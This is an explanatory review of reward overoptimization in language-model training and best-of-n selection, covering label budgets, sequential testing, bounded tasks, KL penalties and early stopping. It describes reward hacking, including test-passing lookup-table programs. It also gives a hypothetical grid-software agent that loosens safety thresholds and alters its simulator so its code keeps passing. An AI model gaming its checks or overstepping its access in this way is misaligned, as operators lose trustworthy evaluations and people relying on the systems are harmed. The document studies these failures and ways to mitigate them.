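When grading is automatic, the operator can also average several answers to each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, and that averaging it out lets the operator detect differences several times smaller. When labels must be paid for, it is better to label more questions. In an example by Miller, grading four answers per question halves the variance of the average score, while grading one answer to each of four times as many questions divides it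 by four for the same labelling cost.

Labels on related prompts provide less information than the same number of labels on unrelated prompts. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error on DROP about three times as large. At that ratio, 1,500 labels would provide as much information as about 160 labels on unrelated prompts. Requests about the same codebase could have a similar effect.

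*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the real error is twice the reported one, the operator needs four times as many labels as planned to reach the intended precision.

The highest score also tends to be too high, an error known as the winner's curse. Suppose that 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, which takes about 600 labels per checkpoint at 60% correct. The highest of the 20 scores will exceed the true quality by about 3.7 points on average. Another 600 labels, on the chosen checkpoint's outputs for new prompts, give an unbiased estimate of its quality.

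### Looking at the results more than once

A test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if the operator uses it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. An operator who plans to collect 1,500 labels, but tests for a difference after every 75 and stops at the first significant result, runs up to 20 tests and has about a 25% chance of a false alarm. Testing 20 separate pairs of equally good checkpoints, each with its own labels, would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

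The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the planned tests. With 20 tests, telling 60% from 55% then takes about 2,900 labels per checkpoint instead of about 1,500. The operator also has to fix the number of tests in advance.

Sequential tests avoid that restriction. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a method called testing by betting. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. If nothing is wrong, no bet is favourable, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20, causing a false alarm, is at most 5%. The operator can therefore check the stake after every label and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

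A simple version compares two checkpoints and tests the hypothesis that the later one is at least as good as the earlier one. Whenever exactly one of them answers a prompt correctly, the operator bets a third of the stake that it was the earlier one. The stake grows by a third if the earlier checkpoint was right and shrinks by a third if the later one was.

Suppose that on 10% of prompts only the earlier checkpoint is right, and on 5% only the later one is, so true performance has fallen by 5 points. The stake then reaches 20 after about 53 disagreements, or about 350 prompts. This is close to the 365 prompts that a fixed-size test of the same hypothesis needs for 80% power. If performance had fallen by 10 points and the checkpoints still disagreed on 15% of prompts, the stake would reach 20 after about 115 prompts, and the operator could stop there.

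Each checkpoint is a new hypothesis, so the operator still has to divide the 5% among them. With 20 checkpoints, each stake has to reach 400 instead of 20. Because the stake grows exponentially, reaching 400 takes only twice as many prompts as reaching 20.

A stake may stay below 20 because there are too few labels to detect a decline, so a low stake is not evidence that performance has held up. Zhou and colleagues therefore set a tolerance and run four tests at once to decide whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it, or changed it by no more than the tolerance. An operator can safely continue training only if the tests find that accuracy has improved or stayed within the tolerance.

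Another approach is a *confidence sequence*, a running interval that has, say, a 95% probability of containing the true value at all checks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) constructs these intervals for benchmarks, using predictions from past results to decide which question to ask next. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports that the samples saved by sequential tests often outweigh the drawbacks of repeated checks.

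*Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (Aolaritei, Lévy and colleagues, 2026) derives confidence sequences that show when a training algorithm is close enough to the optimum of its objective, for a class of problems with a single optimum. If that objective is a proxy, the guarantee covers only the proxy, and the stopping rule could let training continue well past the turning point. The sequence has to use true labels to protect true performance.

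### Using a judge to save labels

A language-model judge can assess every output cheaply, and a few human labels can correct its errors. Zhou and colleagues start with the judge's average prediction over all prompts. When a person labels one prompt, they add

(label − judge's prediction) / relative chance of labelling that prompt.

A prompt with half the usual chance of being labelled counts double, so the corrected estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased.

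The method also needs a rule for choosing which prompts to label. A common approach is to concentrate on those where the judge has low confidence, but this can fail badly when the judge is confident and wrong. Suppose a judge assigns a 99% probability that only the new version of a model answers a prompt correctly, which counts as +1, when in fact only the old version does, which counts as −1. If this prompt had a tenth of the usual chance of being labelled, its correction would be about −20. Bets have to be small enough to allow for such a label, so evidence of an improvement accumulates slowly even if no such label appears.

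Zhou and colleagues instead set a minimum chance of labelling each prompt, in proportion to how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction. On two sets of question-answering data, this needed fewer labels than the other methods they tested. In simulations, the common approach needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. The experiments compared updated models, not checkpoints from an overoptimized run. Confident mistakes are a bigger concern in such a run, because training may favour outputs that the judge and the proxy both overrate.

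Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge with labels from a random sample saves at most half of the labels. Each checkpoint would then need at least 750 labels instead of 1,500. An operator training a frontier model may have no judge more accurate than that model.

An operator can sometimes tell that the labeling budget is too small before buying any labels. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) calculates, from the models' predictions alone, a minimum number of labels needed to identify the best of several models on a fixed set of examples. If the budget is below that minimum, no choice of examples to label can identify the best model, so the operator has to buy more labels, compare fewer models or accept a larger error. If the labels run out before the best model is identified, the method returns its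 best choice with a guaranteed limit on how much worse it can be than the true best.

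## What does bounding the task change?

Bounding a task doesn't remove the turning point. The coding request in the first section called for one program, chosen from at most fifty candidates, yet its turning point came at eight candidates. A service that used all fifty would return a working program 48% of the time, compared with 72.5% at the peak. Limits can still help, but their effect depends on what they restrict.

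### Caps on search

A cap on candidates or training steps prevents overoptimization only if it is at or below the turning point. In the coding example, a cap of five is safe and sacrifices little, since 70% of the returned programs still work. A cap of fifty allows overoptimization but limits the damage.

Caps usually come from prices and deadlines, which have nothing to do with the turning point. If candidates become ten times cheaper, a customer who could afford five can now buy fifty, and doing so lowers the success rate from 70% to 48%.

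Even a cap that is too high makes testing easier, because an operator who will never draw more than 32 candidates needs evidence only up to n = 32.

A single cap may not suit every task. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* includes a task in which a robot places a banana. When the simulator understated the arm's response to commands, the robot committed a safety violation in 40% of attempts at n = 5 and 80% at n = 50, although it placed the banana every time. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, and the researchers picked this task because it showed a large effect.

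### Stopping to save money

Some rules choose the number of candidates separately for each request, by weighing the cost of another candidate against what it might add. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as the Pandora's box problem from economics, in which someone pays to open boxes one at a time and keeps the best prize. If each candidate costs c and the distribution of scores v is known, the best rule is to stop at the first score that reaches a threshold τ, where

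average of max(v − τ, 0) = c.

At that threshold, the expected improvement from one more candidate equals its cost.

In practice the distribution is unknown, so the algorithm fits a curve to the upper half of the scores it has seen and uses an optimistic estimate of the threshold. In tests on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, it matched ordinary best-of-n with 15–35% fewer candidates for all but the lowest quality targets. But the tests measured quality by the reward model's own scores, so they don't show whether the answers were any better.

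This kind of rule can stop far past the turning point. In the earlier example, an output at percentile u of the proxy's ranking has true value u − u¹⁰⁰. If the score is the percentile itself, the threshold is 1 − √(2c).

| Cost per candidate | Threshold | Average candidates drawn | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
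| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.36 |

Every row is optimal for the score minus the cost. As candidates get cheaper, the rule searches longer and the true value collapses.

The algorithm that Kalayci and colleagues tested treats all scores above the estimated 99th percentile as equally good, so it stops when it finds one. This takes about 100 candidates on average if the estimate is right. The rule loosely caps optimization, but it protects true performance only if the turning point lies beyond the cap.

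### Shorter horizons

A time limit on the task itself shortens its horizon, the number of steps over which consequences count. In the simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, the discount factor γ sets the horizon, because rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away count for little. To isolate the effect of γ, they generated new random processes with 8 to 64 states and 2 to 16 actions, and drew γ uniformly between 0 and 1.

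Short-sighted agents had smaller falls. The fitted line for the size of the fall is 0.0033 + 0.0070γ, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. It gives 0.007 at a horizon of about two steps and 0.010 at about 100 steps. The trend is statistically clear, but γ explains less than 1% of the variation, so a short horizon offers very little protection. Restricting the number of actions didn't help either, as processes with fewer actions had very slightly larger falls.

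Optimizing a proxy can start to hurt even when the task is a single decision. In the one-step choice between a polished guess, a checked answer and no answer, true value fell from 0.67 to 0.40 after training reached the boundary of the polytope.

These simulations applied the same γ to both rewards, so they describe tasks that really are short. Scoring a long task over a short horizon adds an error to the proxy. The robot's simulator, for example, ran only five control steps ahead in attempts that could last 200. An action can score well over five steps but leave the arm badly placed for the rest of the attempt. The experiments don't show how much this matters, because the accurate simulator used for comparison also ran only five steps ahead.

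### Limits on scope, resources and information

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that optimizing a system harder for a bounded task can make it safer. He pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation and engineering design. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

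His argument depends on what the objective penalizes. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because designing for speed removes everything that speed doesn't require. Similarly, if the objective penalizes a translation system for using computation, optimization tends to remove abilities that translation doesn't need. Effects outside the task's time and place don't raise the score, so optimization doesn't favour them. If the objective also penalizes side effects that matter to people, harder optimization reduces those effects.

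This is a good argument about harm outside the task, but overoptimization often happens inside it. There, penalizing resource use discourages exploits that need a lot of resources but can favor those that need few. The lookup table in the coding example stays within the task, finishes quickly and uses almost no computation, so a penalty would make it look even better compared with an honest attempt. In the legal-reasoning experiment, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and a length penalty would have pushed against that.

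The penalty for side effects has a similar weakness. Drexler suggests using learned models of human approval to recognize unwanted effects, but such a model is itself a proxy, so optimizing it can also start to hurt past some point. He also gives an example of a doubtful proxy for the task itself. The chatbot XiaoIce was trained partly to make conversations as long as possible. He presents this as a risk and doesn't claim that bounded services are always benign.

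His point about information is more useful here. A system can't perform a task that requires information it doesn't have, and a language model can't write a lookup table of expected outputs it has never seen. Suppose the coding service keeps the tests private, and the one program in 100 that would have been a lookup table is just a poor program instead. The chance of returning a working program becomes

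0.8 × (1 − 0.61ⁿ),

which is 78% at n = 8 and levels off at 80%. The turning point has become a plateau. The gain would be smaller if the model needed the tests to understand the request, or if it could work out the expected outputs from repeated feedback.

### Fewer possible outcomes

A bound can also limit the outcomes a system can cause. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* shows why this could matter for a very capable agent. In its model, a designer gives the agent a proxy that scores outcomes. The agent learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

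The paper compares the result with two baselines. The first is the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the true reward. It achieves little but is mostly harmless; for example, an untrained robot may just fall over and stay there. The second is an agent that knows the environment and optimizes an arbitrary reward, which can do great damage because it is competent. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen level between the two.

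The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could produce it, averaged over the possible environments. Let p be the largest attainability of any outcome. In the simplest version of the model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, a share b of outcomes is safe, and the designer wants a safe result with probability s. The proxy must then carry at least

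(1/p) × [s·log₂(s/b) + (1 − s)·log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward.

To see why, suppose the outcomes are randomly divided into 1/p groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so in nearly every group, the outcome that scores highest on the proxy has to be safe. The expression in brackets is the information needed for one group. If 1% of outcomes are safe and the target is 90%, it comes to 5.5 bits.

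| Largest attainability (p) | Minimum information in the proxy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 550 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.5 million bits |

A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the last row needs at least 5.5 million comparisons.

A system that can only return one of a few labels is in the top row, because it can always return any of them. An agent that maintains and runs a company's software is much further down. Its outcome is the whole future history of requests, data and logs, and it could rarely produce any particular history. The paper suggests that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of safe histories.

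It gives the example of a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing. If the agent could only propose code changes and had no access to the thresholds or the simulator, it could do neither without someone's approval.

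The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, which is rarely true. An extension allows groups of outcomes with equal value, and p is then the attainability of a whole group. The paper argues that this helps little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

The formula also gives only a minimum. A small set of outcomes makes a safe proxy feasible, but the designer still has to find one. The example with three possible responses had only three outcomes, all attainable, and its proxy still led to overoptimization.

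The earlier result that even a poorly informed proxy can help an agent of limited capability comes from another theorem in the paper, Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the best uninformed policies and multiplies the probability of each by exp(λ × its expected proxy score), where λ is the pressure. As λ rises from zero, true value initially changes at a rate equal to its average covariance with the proxy score across the starting policies. A weakly informative proxy can make that rate positive if those policies sometimes differ in true value. But the theorem proves only that a good λ exists for some proxy, and doesn't show how to calculate it for the proxy an operator has.

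### Repeating a narrow task

Narrow tasks that a service performs many times are the easiest to calibrate. If testing a setting takes 1,500 labels, that is few for a service that does the job 100,000 times. For a one-off task, the operator has to rely on results from similar tasks, where performance may peak at a different setting.

Narrowing the task may also allow more improvement from the same preference data. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, the ceiling on improvement depends on pM, where M is the number of comparisons and p here is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. Raising p from 1% to 100% therefore raises the ceiling as much as collecting 100 times as many comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, that change raises the ceiling from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations of true value. Their experiment didn't vary how narrow the task was, so this part of the model is untested.

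Calibration works less well when a service uses one setting for a mixture of tasks. Suppose that true value at percentile u is u − u⁴ for half of the tasks and u − u¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for the other half. If the exponent is k, the expected true value of the best of n is

V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + k),

which peaks at n = √k. The two kinds of task therefore peak at n = 2 and n = 100.

| Candidates compared (n) | Tasks that peak at 2 | Tasks that peak at 100 | Average |
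|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for all tasks | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 6 for all tasks | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 100 for all tasks | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 2 or 100, as appropriate | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

If every task must use the same n, the best choice is 6, which isn't optimal for any of them. Given enough labels from the mixture, Khalaf and colleagues' method would correctly return 6. The averaged curve has a single peak, so you can't tell from its shape that it combines two kinds of task.

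Imperfect sorting recovers much of the loss. If the operator can tell the two kinds apart 90% of the time, the best settings for the two groups are n = 2 and n = 83, and the average is 0.63. But each group needs its own labels, so splitting tasks into many small groups soon requires a lot of labeling. Splitting is worthwhile mainly where the curves clearly differ, as in the public benchmarks where all the harmful cases involved code.

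A shared setting worked unevenly in the robot experiments. For each type of simulator error, the researchers fitted one weighting of safety against task progress and used it for all tasks. When the simulator exaggerated the arm's response, the fitted weighting raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 in one group of tasks, but only from 52.3% to 53.9% across 57 tasks not used for fitting. When the simulator understated the response, the fitted weighting made results worse.

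### Whether mistakes can be undone

If outputs are only drafts and the operator keeps the earlier versions, detecting a drop in quality late wastes computation but needn't make the final result worse. A service that has drawn 1,000 candidates can still return the highest-scoring of the first eight, and a developer can restore an earlier checkpoint. Optimizing past the point of peak quality is even useful because it shows where quality starts to fall, and experts can grade the worse outputs before anyone relies on them.

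When actions take effect immediately, obtaining a true label usually means letting the action happen. The robot in the experiments carried out each chosen action for five control steps before choosing again. When the simulator understated the arm's response, the number of chosen actions it wrongly predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 as n increased, with 400 attempts at each n. When it overstated the response, the number rose from 16 to 42. With a physical robot, discovering the problem by raising n would mean causing real safety violations.

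The harm from late detection depends on how many outputs take effect before the alarm. The betting test in the previous section needed about 350 labelled prompts to detect a fall of 5 percentage points. If users were already relying on the outputs and experts labelled every one, the fall would cause about 18 extra failures before the alarm. If experts labelled only one output in twenty, it would cause about 350. If the outputs were still drafts that nobody relied on, none of these failures would take effect.

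For irreversible actions, the operator therefore has to set a limit in advance, using a simulator, past records or trials where failure does little harm. If those conditions differ from real use, the limit can be too strict or too loose.

An operator can sometimes reduce the problem by separating the work from its effects. The agent in the electricity example could write and test its changes on a copy of the grid software, leaving engineers to decide whether to install them. Most of its work would then be drafts, as long as it couldn't alter the tests.

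## What does stopping early cost, and when is another remedy better?

Operators rarely know exactly where the turning point is, so they may stop too early and miss further improvement, or stop too late, after results have started to decline. The best place to stop depends on how likely each error is and how large the loss would be.

In the coding example, suppose the service has drawn eight candidate programs and could go on to 100. The test scores don't show whether the one program in 100 that passes every test is a worthless lookup table or the only one that always works.

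| The rare program | Success at n = 8 | Success at n = 100 | Effect of going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a lookup table | 72.5% | 29.3% | −43.2 points |
| always works | 80.2% | 92.7% | +12.5 points |

If q is the probability that it is a lookup table, going on raises the expected success rate only when

(1 − q) × 12.5 > q × 43.2,

which means that q must be below about 22%. The service should therefore stop at eight unless it is at least 78% sure that the rare program is sound. In general, going on is worthwhile only while the probability of harm is below gain/(gain + harm). Computing costs lower that limit further.

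A similar rule applies when the turning point could be anywhere in a range. Suppose stopping early loses g in performance for each step before the turning point, and stopping late loses h for each step after it. The operator should stop when the probability of having passed the turning point reaches g/(g + h). If the turning point is equally likely to be anywhere between steps 100 and 300, and performance falls four times as fast as it rose, that happens at step 140. If performance falls only a quarter as fast as it rose, it happens at step 260.

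Stopping too early or too late can lose much of the true reward in practice. The angle rule of Karwowski and colleagues stopped too early and lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. Stopping too late lost only about 3 points in the medical rubric run that Yang, Guo and colleagues trained, but it can lose all of the true reward. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole that the proxy rewarded. The model's true reward, scored without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

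### How much a perfect stop could gain

A perfect rule would stop every run at its best point, so its advantage over having no rule is the most that any stopping rule can gain. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured this maximum gain in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, for models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Every 512 tokens, they copied the unfinished chain and had the model answer from the copy, while the original chain continued to at most 4,096 tokens.

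Here the optimization pressure is the length of the reasoning. The proxy is less explicit than in the other cases because no reward model scores the reasoning as it grows, so a loss of accuracy with length only resembles overoptimization.

The perfect rule, called an oracle, used the correct answers to choose where to stop each chain. The table compares it with two alternatives on math benchmark problems.

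| Stopping rule | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Average tokens | Accuracy, 7B model | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| Stop when answers agree | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |

The oracle got two more answers right out of 110 for the smaller model (1.8 points) and two more out of 80 for the larger one (2.5 points), so both figures are rough. None of the usable rules, 44 for the smaller model and 21 for the larger, improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. In this setting, the main benefit of stopping early is that answers use fewer tokens.

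The gain is small because these models rarely lose a correct answer. The researchers took 379 points in the smaller model's reasoning where it had a correct answer, and continued the reasoning four times from each. In 348 cases, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

Accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens because easier problems finished early, leaving the harder ones. The chains that were still running improved by 8.5 points over the same interval. An operator who read the drop as a sign that further reasoning was hurting accuracy would have stopped chains that were still improving.

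To decide whether to stop, an operator has to compare the probability that the current answer is correct with the probability that the final answer will be. If two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but their current answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being correct, only the first should stop. In another test, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a misleading hint into chains that had reached a correct answer. A rule based only on the current answer would have stopped immediately after the hint, when only 32% of the answers were correct. When the chains continued, 94% ended correctly.

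The oracle gain is larger when the proxy is strong and true reward falls steeply. In the run by Deng and colleagues, stopping at the peak would have left true reward 0.315 higher than one pass through the data did.

### A penalty on divergence

A stop leaves the proxy unchanged and limits how far the system pushes it. Other remedies change what the system optimizes, and the most common is a KL penalty. Instead of the average proxy score alone, training maximizes

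average proxy score − β × KL divergence from the starting policy.

The policy settles where a higher proxy score is no longer worth the extra divergence. A larger β makes it settle closer to its starting point.

Gao and colleagues found that penalizing the policy's divergence from its starting point did not beat early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's size, so the penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings.

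Choosing β therefore requires much the same information as choosing when to stop. It can also take more compute, because each β needs its own training run, while a single run without a penalty passes through many possible stopping points. But a penalty keeps working when nobody is monitoring the run.

More recent work changes the penalty during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that weakening the penalty in stages worked notably better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically replacing the starting policy in the formula with the current one worked better still. The baseline for this comparison was a fixed penalty, not a run stopped at the best possible moment.

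A KL penalty also doesn't correct the proxy's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty only makes the system maximize the same faulty score over a smaller set of policies. The paper also cites large reinforcement learning runs that succeeded without the penalty, including one with rule-based rewards.

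Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, while being no more useful than the starting policy.

Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could behave normally 99% of the time and produce outputs with errors above 1,000 in the other 1%. That raises the average proxy score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. If the policy instead produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by 10 this way requires a divergence of about 10 nats,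 however large t is.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the true value has no upper limit, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, then weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit.

In tests by Kwa and colleagues, reward models looked light-tailed. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but a policy that returned the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the original policy by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score, which is a very poor way to exploit the proxy. However, Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall with ordinary reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors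 depended on the true value. An operator who relies on the favourable result therefore has to know both how heavy the tail of the errors is and how the errors relate to quality, and a histogram of proxy scores doesn't show how they relate to quality.

### Soft selection

Soft best-of-n, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes it, picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of always returning the top one. The probability of picking a candidate is proportional to

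exp(λ × proxy score).

When λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. At values in between, a single overrated candidate no longer decides the result.

In the coding example, poor programs pass 10 tests, honest attempts pass 19, and the rare program passes 20. The table shows the success rate when the service draws very many candidates.

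| λ | Success if the rare program is a lookup table | Success if it always works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 76% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 5 | 17% | 96% |
| no limit (best-of-n) | 0% | 100% |

With λ = 0.6, soft selection beats the best hard stop, which reached 72.5% at n = 8, because extra candidates no longer make the lookup table much more likely to be selected. But λ also has a turning point, and the right value depends on whether the rare program works, so the operator again needs true labels or an assumption about that program.

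Unlike ordinary best-of-n, soft selection also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ.

Khalaf and colleagues found that a suitable λ reduced the winner's curse in a simple simulated case. Their theorem about turning points does not cover soft selection, so their method for finding the best n can't simply be used to choose λ. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* tested four values of the constant in robot experiments with 75 candidate actions. No single value was best for both task success and safety under every type of simulator error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

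### Pessimistic scoring

A pessimistic method trusts a high score less when the score is more likely to be wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed one after analysing the two errors in best-of-n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with true values between 0 and 1, they proved that best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most about

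C/n + ε√n.

The first term is the loss from stopping too soon. C measures how rare good responses are. For example, if the comparison policy returns a random correct answer and 10% of the starting policy's answers are correct, C is 10. The second term is the loss from stopping too late, which grows with ε, the typical size of the reward model's error on ordinary responses.

This simplified sum is smallest at n = (2C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 10, that is about 34 candidates when ε is 0.1 and about 160 when ε is 0.01. These numbers only illustrate how the best n changes with ε, because the formula omits constants that matter and covers the worst case.

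Their method draws the candidates and sets a threshold on the proxy score. It never returns a response that scores below the threshold. Above the threshold, the chance of returning a response is proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, whereas under soft selection that chance grows exponentially with the score. The linear rule maximizes the proxy score minus a penalty on chi-squared divergence. This penalty is much harsher than a KL penalty on policies that favour very rare outputs. In the example with errors above 1,000, the KL divergence was 0.15 nats, but the chi-squared divergence would be about 100,000.

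With the right penalty, the method achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, which best-of-n can't always match even with a perfectly chosen n. For any fixed penalty, the guarantee holds no matter how many candidates the operator draws. But the right penalty strength is about ε/√C, and the operator doesn't know ε or C without evidence about true quality.

The tests compared this pessimistic method, using the penalty strength that worked best, with best-of-8,192. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest reward model, the pessimistic method raised accuracy by 0.9% relative to a single draw, while best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6%. The pessimistic method did better in 8 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues expected this on tasks where answers are only right or wrong, because a well-chosen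 n has nearly the same guarantee there.

**Subtracting uncertainty.** Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that penalizing the whole distribution is too conservative, and that this earlier method rarely beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. They adjust the score of each response instead:

adjusted score = proxy score − λ × prediction error.

The prediction error comes from a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network does this badly for unusual responses, so those lose the most reward. Training the network requires prompts and sampled responses, but no true labels.

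The method was tested on answers from Llama 3.2 3B, after the small network had been trained only on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). The first column of results shows the accuracy that a perfect choice of n would give with the ordinary reward model. The other columns show accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model, best n | Reward model | Adjusted score | Prediction error only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
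| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The adjusted score beat a perfect stop only on GSM8K, but it improved on best-of-512 on all three benchmarks. The method in the last column ignores the reward model's score and returns the most typical response. It did best on both unfamiliar benchmarks, which suggests that the reward model was doing more harm than good there. Yu and colleagues also found that typical responses were more likely to follow the required answer format, which probably explains some of the gain.

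Someone still has to choose the strength of the penalty. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 ranged from 72.5% with a weak penalty to 81.0% with a stronger one, and the researchers needed known correct answers to measure the difference. Like the outlier alarm described earlier, the method can't distinguish an unusually good response from an unusually bad one.

### Remedies that can beat a perfect stop

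Stopping early can only return a policy or output that the original optimization reached. A remedy that changes how the optimization proceeds can produce a better one.

Deng and colleagues first trained their model briefly on correct, loophole-free examples and recorded the main directions in which its weights changed. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. The table compares versions with one, five and ten directions per weight matrix.

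| Training method | Peak true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All three restricted runs ended above the ordinary run's peak. If each figure comes from all 1,498 held-out problems, its standard error is about 0.013, so most of the advantage over stopping the ordinary run at its peak could be chance. The advantage over not stopping is far too large to be chance. The method removes the need to find the turning point but requires clean examples, which themselves carry information about the true objective.

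*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a similar result for clinical counselling and creative writing. Response quality began to fall during training with the ordinary reward model, but with penalties added to the reward, it kept improving for much longer and finished above the ordinary run's peak on both tasks.

### When a hard stop is the better tool

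Gui and colleagues compared a hard stop with soft selection on the same 65 combinations of reward model and benchmark as in their audit. The hard stop capped n at a value chosen using labelled outputs, and the soft method weighted candidates by rank.

| Gain over best-of-32 | Hard cap | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 combinations | 0.0085 | 0.0068 |
| The six where top-scoring outputs were worse than average | 0.0924 | 0.0916 |

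The gains are shares of correct answers, so the overall difference is 0.17 percentage points (95% interval −0.03 to 0.36), which doesn't clearly favor either method. The cap required true labels, but it left n unchanged wherever those labels showed no sign of harm. Soft selection changed how the system chose in every case, including the many where picking the top-scoring answer worked well.

A hard stop is the better choice when the operator can get labels near the turning point but doesn't know why the proxy fails there. It works against any kind of error, as long as the labels show when true performance starts to fall. Each alternative relies on the errors being of a particular kind. A KL penalty is meant for errors that grow with distance from the starting policy, pessimism for errors in unusual responses, and an ensemble for errors that its members don't share. A hard stop is also better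 when overshooting does much more harm than stopping short, because the operator can set it early and check it easily.

Stopping early is a poor choice when optimizing the proxy hurts from the first step, as in three of the six bad combinations, because the best cap is then n = 1. In those cases, optimizing the proxy can help only if the proxy is improved first. Another remedy is also worth trying when the ordinary peak is far below what the task requires, because no stopping rule can give a better result than that peak.

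Operators can combine early stopping with another remedy. A remedy often delays the fall in true reward without preventing it, so the operator has to find the new turning point. In the run by Deng and colleagues with ten directions, true reward still fell from a peak of 0.541 to 0.510 after two passes. Stopping at the peak would have avoided that loss.
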